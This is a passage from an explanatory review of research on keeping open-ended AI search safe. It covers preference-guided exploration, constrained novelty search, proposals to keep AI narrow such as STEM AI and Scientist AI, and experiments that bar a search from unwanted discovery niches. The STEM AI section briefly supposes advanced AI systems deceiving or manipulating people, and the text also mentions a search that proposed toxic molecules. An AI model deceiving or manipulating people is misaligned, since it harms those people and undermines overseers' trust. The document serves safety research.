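In a different room, people were assumed to want agents to push a box as far as possible. Agents trained with this preference moved the box to more places than agents trained only for variety. The preference helped because it directed exploration towards something useful, but it had nothing to do with safety.

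Hussonnois and colleagues mostly simulated the human preferences with a formula. With only 40 comparisons to learn from, the agents were about as unsafe as agents given no preferences. Even the successful agents sometimes entered hazards, and they had explored without preferences at the start of training. That is acceptable in a simulated room, but not where entering a hazard even once could be catastrophic.

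Two other studies found that constraints and variety can increase together, but neither isolates the effect of a safety bound. In *Trajectory First* (2025), a novelty search constrained to near-optimal performance produced better and more varied behaviour than ordinary novelty search. The researchers attribute much of the gain to a better way of generating candidates, so the constraint may have contributed little.

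In *Structure Liberates*, Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write research plans from a set of earlier papers. Some models were trained on plans that led to a real later paper, and others on plans in which an AI model had chosen a new direction. The models trained on plans leading to real papers wrote more varied plans in all eight model families tested, and their plans scored 2.0% higher for quality. But this constraint applied only to the training examples. When the models wrote their own plans, they had no set target and could take any direction.

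### Proposals to keep AI narrow

Some safety proposals would confine the whole AI system. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes "STEM AI", in which developers would train a system on abstract science and mathematics and avoid anything that would teach it to model people. A system that can't model people should be less able to deceive or manipulate them.

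AlphaZero and AlphaDev give some support to the idea that open-ended search can be bounded without losing its point, since both made discoveries without a model of people. But a search without such a model can still produce harmful results, as the program that proposed toxic molecules did.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a system confined in a different way, called Scientist AI. It would have broad knowledge of the world but no goals of its own and almost no ability to act. It could only give its best estimate of how probable something is, so it could not choose an answer to serve some other purpose. AlphaZero, by contrast, has very narrow knowledge and a clear goal, so its success is little evidence about whether Scientist AI would be inventive.

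The usual objection is that broader systems will outcompete narrow ones. Hubinger acknowledges that narrowness could be a major disadvantage if general AI is feasible and the economy needs it. General AI looks much more feasible than it did in 2020, because general models have since solved problems far beyond the reach of AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024), the leading AI companies also openly aim to build AI that can do anything a human can.

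Narrow systems can still compete with general ones on narrow tasks, such as finding ways to multiply small matrices. For other tasks, their supporters need to change what they compete against. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes building other things instead of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, which no one would be allowed to build. Narrow AI would then not have to beat general AI, but this depends on whether governments could enforce the ban and whether people would accept giving up any discoveries that only general systems can make.

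### Finding the good without the bad

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which they call selective discovery. It would use an "innovation engine", an evolutionary program that keeps the best picture it has found for each of many categories. A picture from one category can become the parent of a better picture in another.

In the test, the search receives a list of wanted niches and a list of unwanted ones. It has to produce high-scoring pictures in the wanted niches without ever producing one in an unwanted niche. The designers can influence the search by choosing which niches to breed from.

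Suppose a search should produce lighthouses but not missiles. Breeding from tall, pointed shapes might lead quickly to a lighthouse, but it could also produce a missile. Breeding from houses and towers might be slower but safer. Closing off the unwanted niches loses little if most wanted niches have a safe route like this, but the hopeful view is harder to defend if the routes usually run through the unwanted ones.

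Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simpler version for novelty search, in which the search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This is difficult because a search normally identifies bad behaviours by trying them.

A good experiment would also measure how many wanted discoveries the safety bound prevents. Researchers could run the same search with no niches banned, with the dangerous niches banned, and with an equal number of randomly chosen niches banned. If banning the dangerous niches prevented many more wanted discoveries than banning random ones, that would be evidence that wanted discoveries tend to lie in or near dangerous niches. Repeating the comparison with longer lists of banned niches would show how the loss grows as the bound tightens.

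Even if 300 independent runs produced no unwanted discoveries, researchers could be only about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1% per run. That estimate would apply only to runs of the same length under the same conditions, and an open-ended search is meant to keep going.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose another experiment, in which researchers would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, make several copies of it, and continue each copy with different random choices. If the copies produced similar things, a limited number of trials could give useful warning. If they soon produced very different things, even a long safe record would be weak evidence about the next run.
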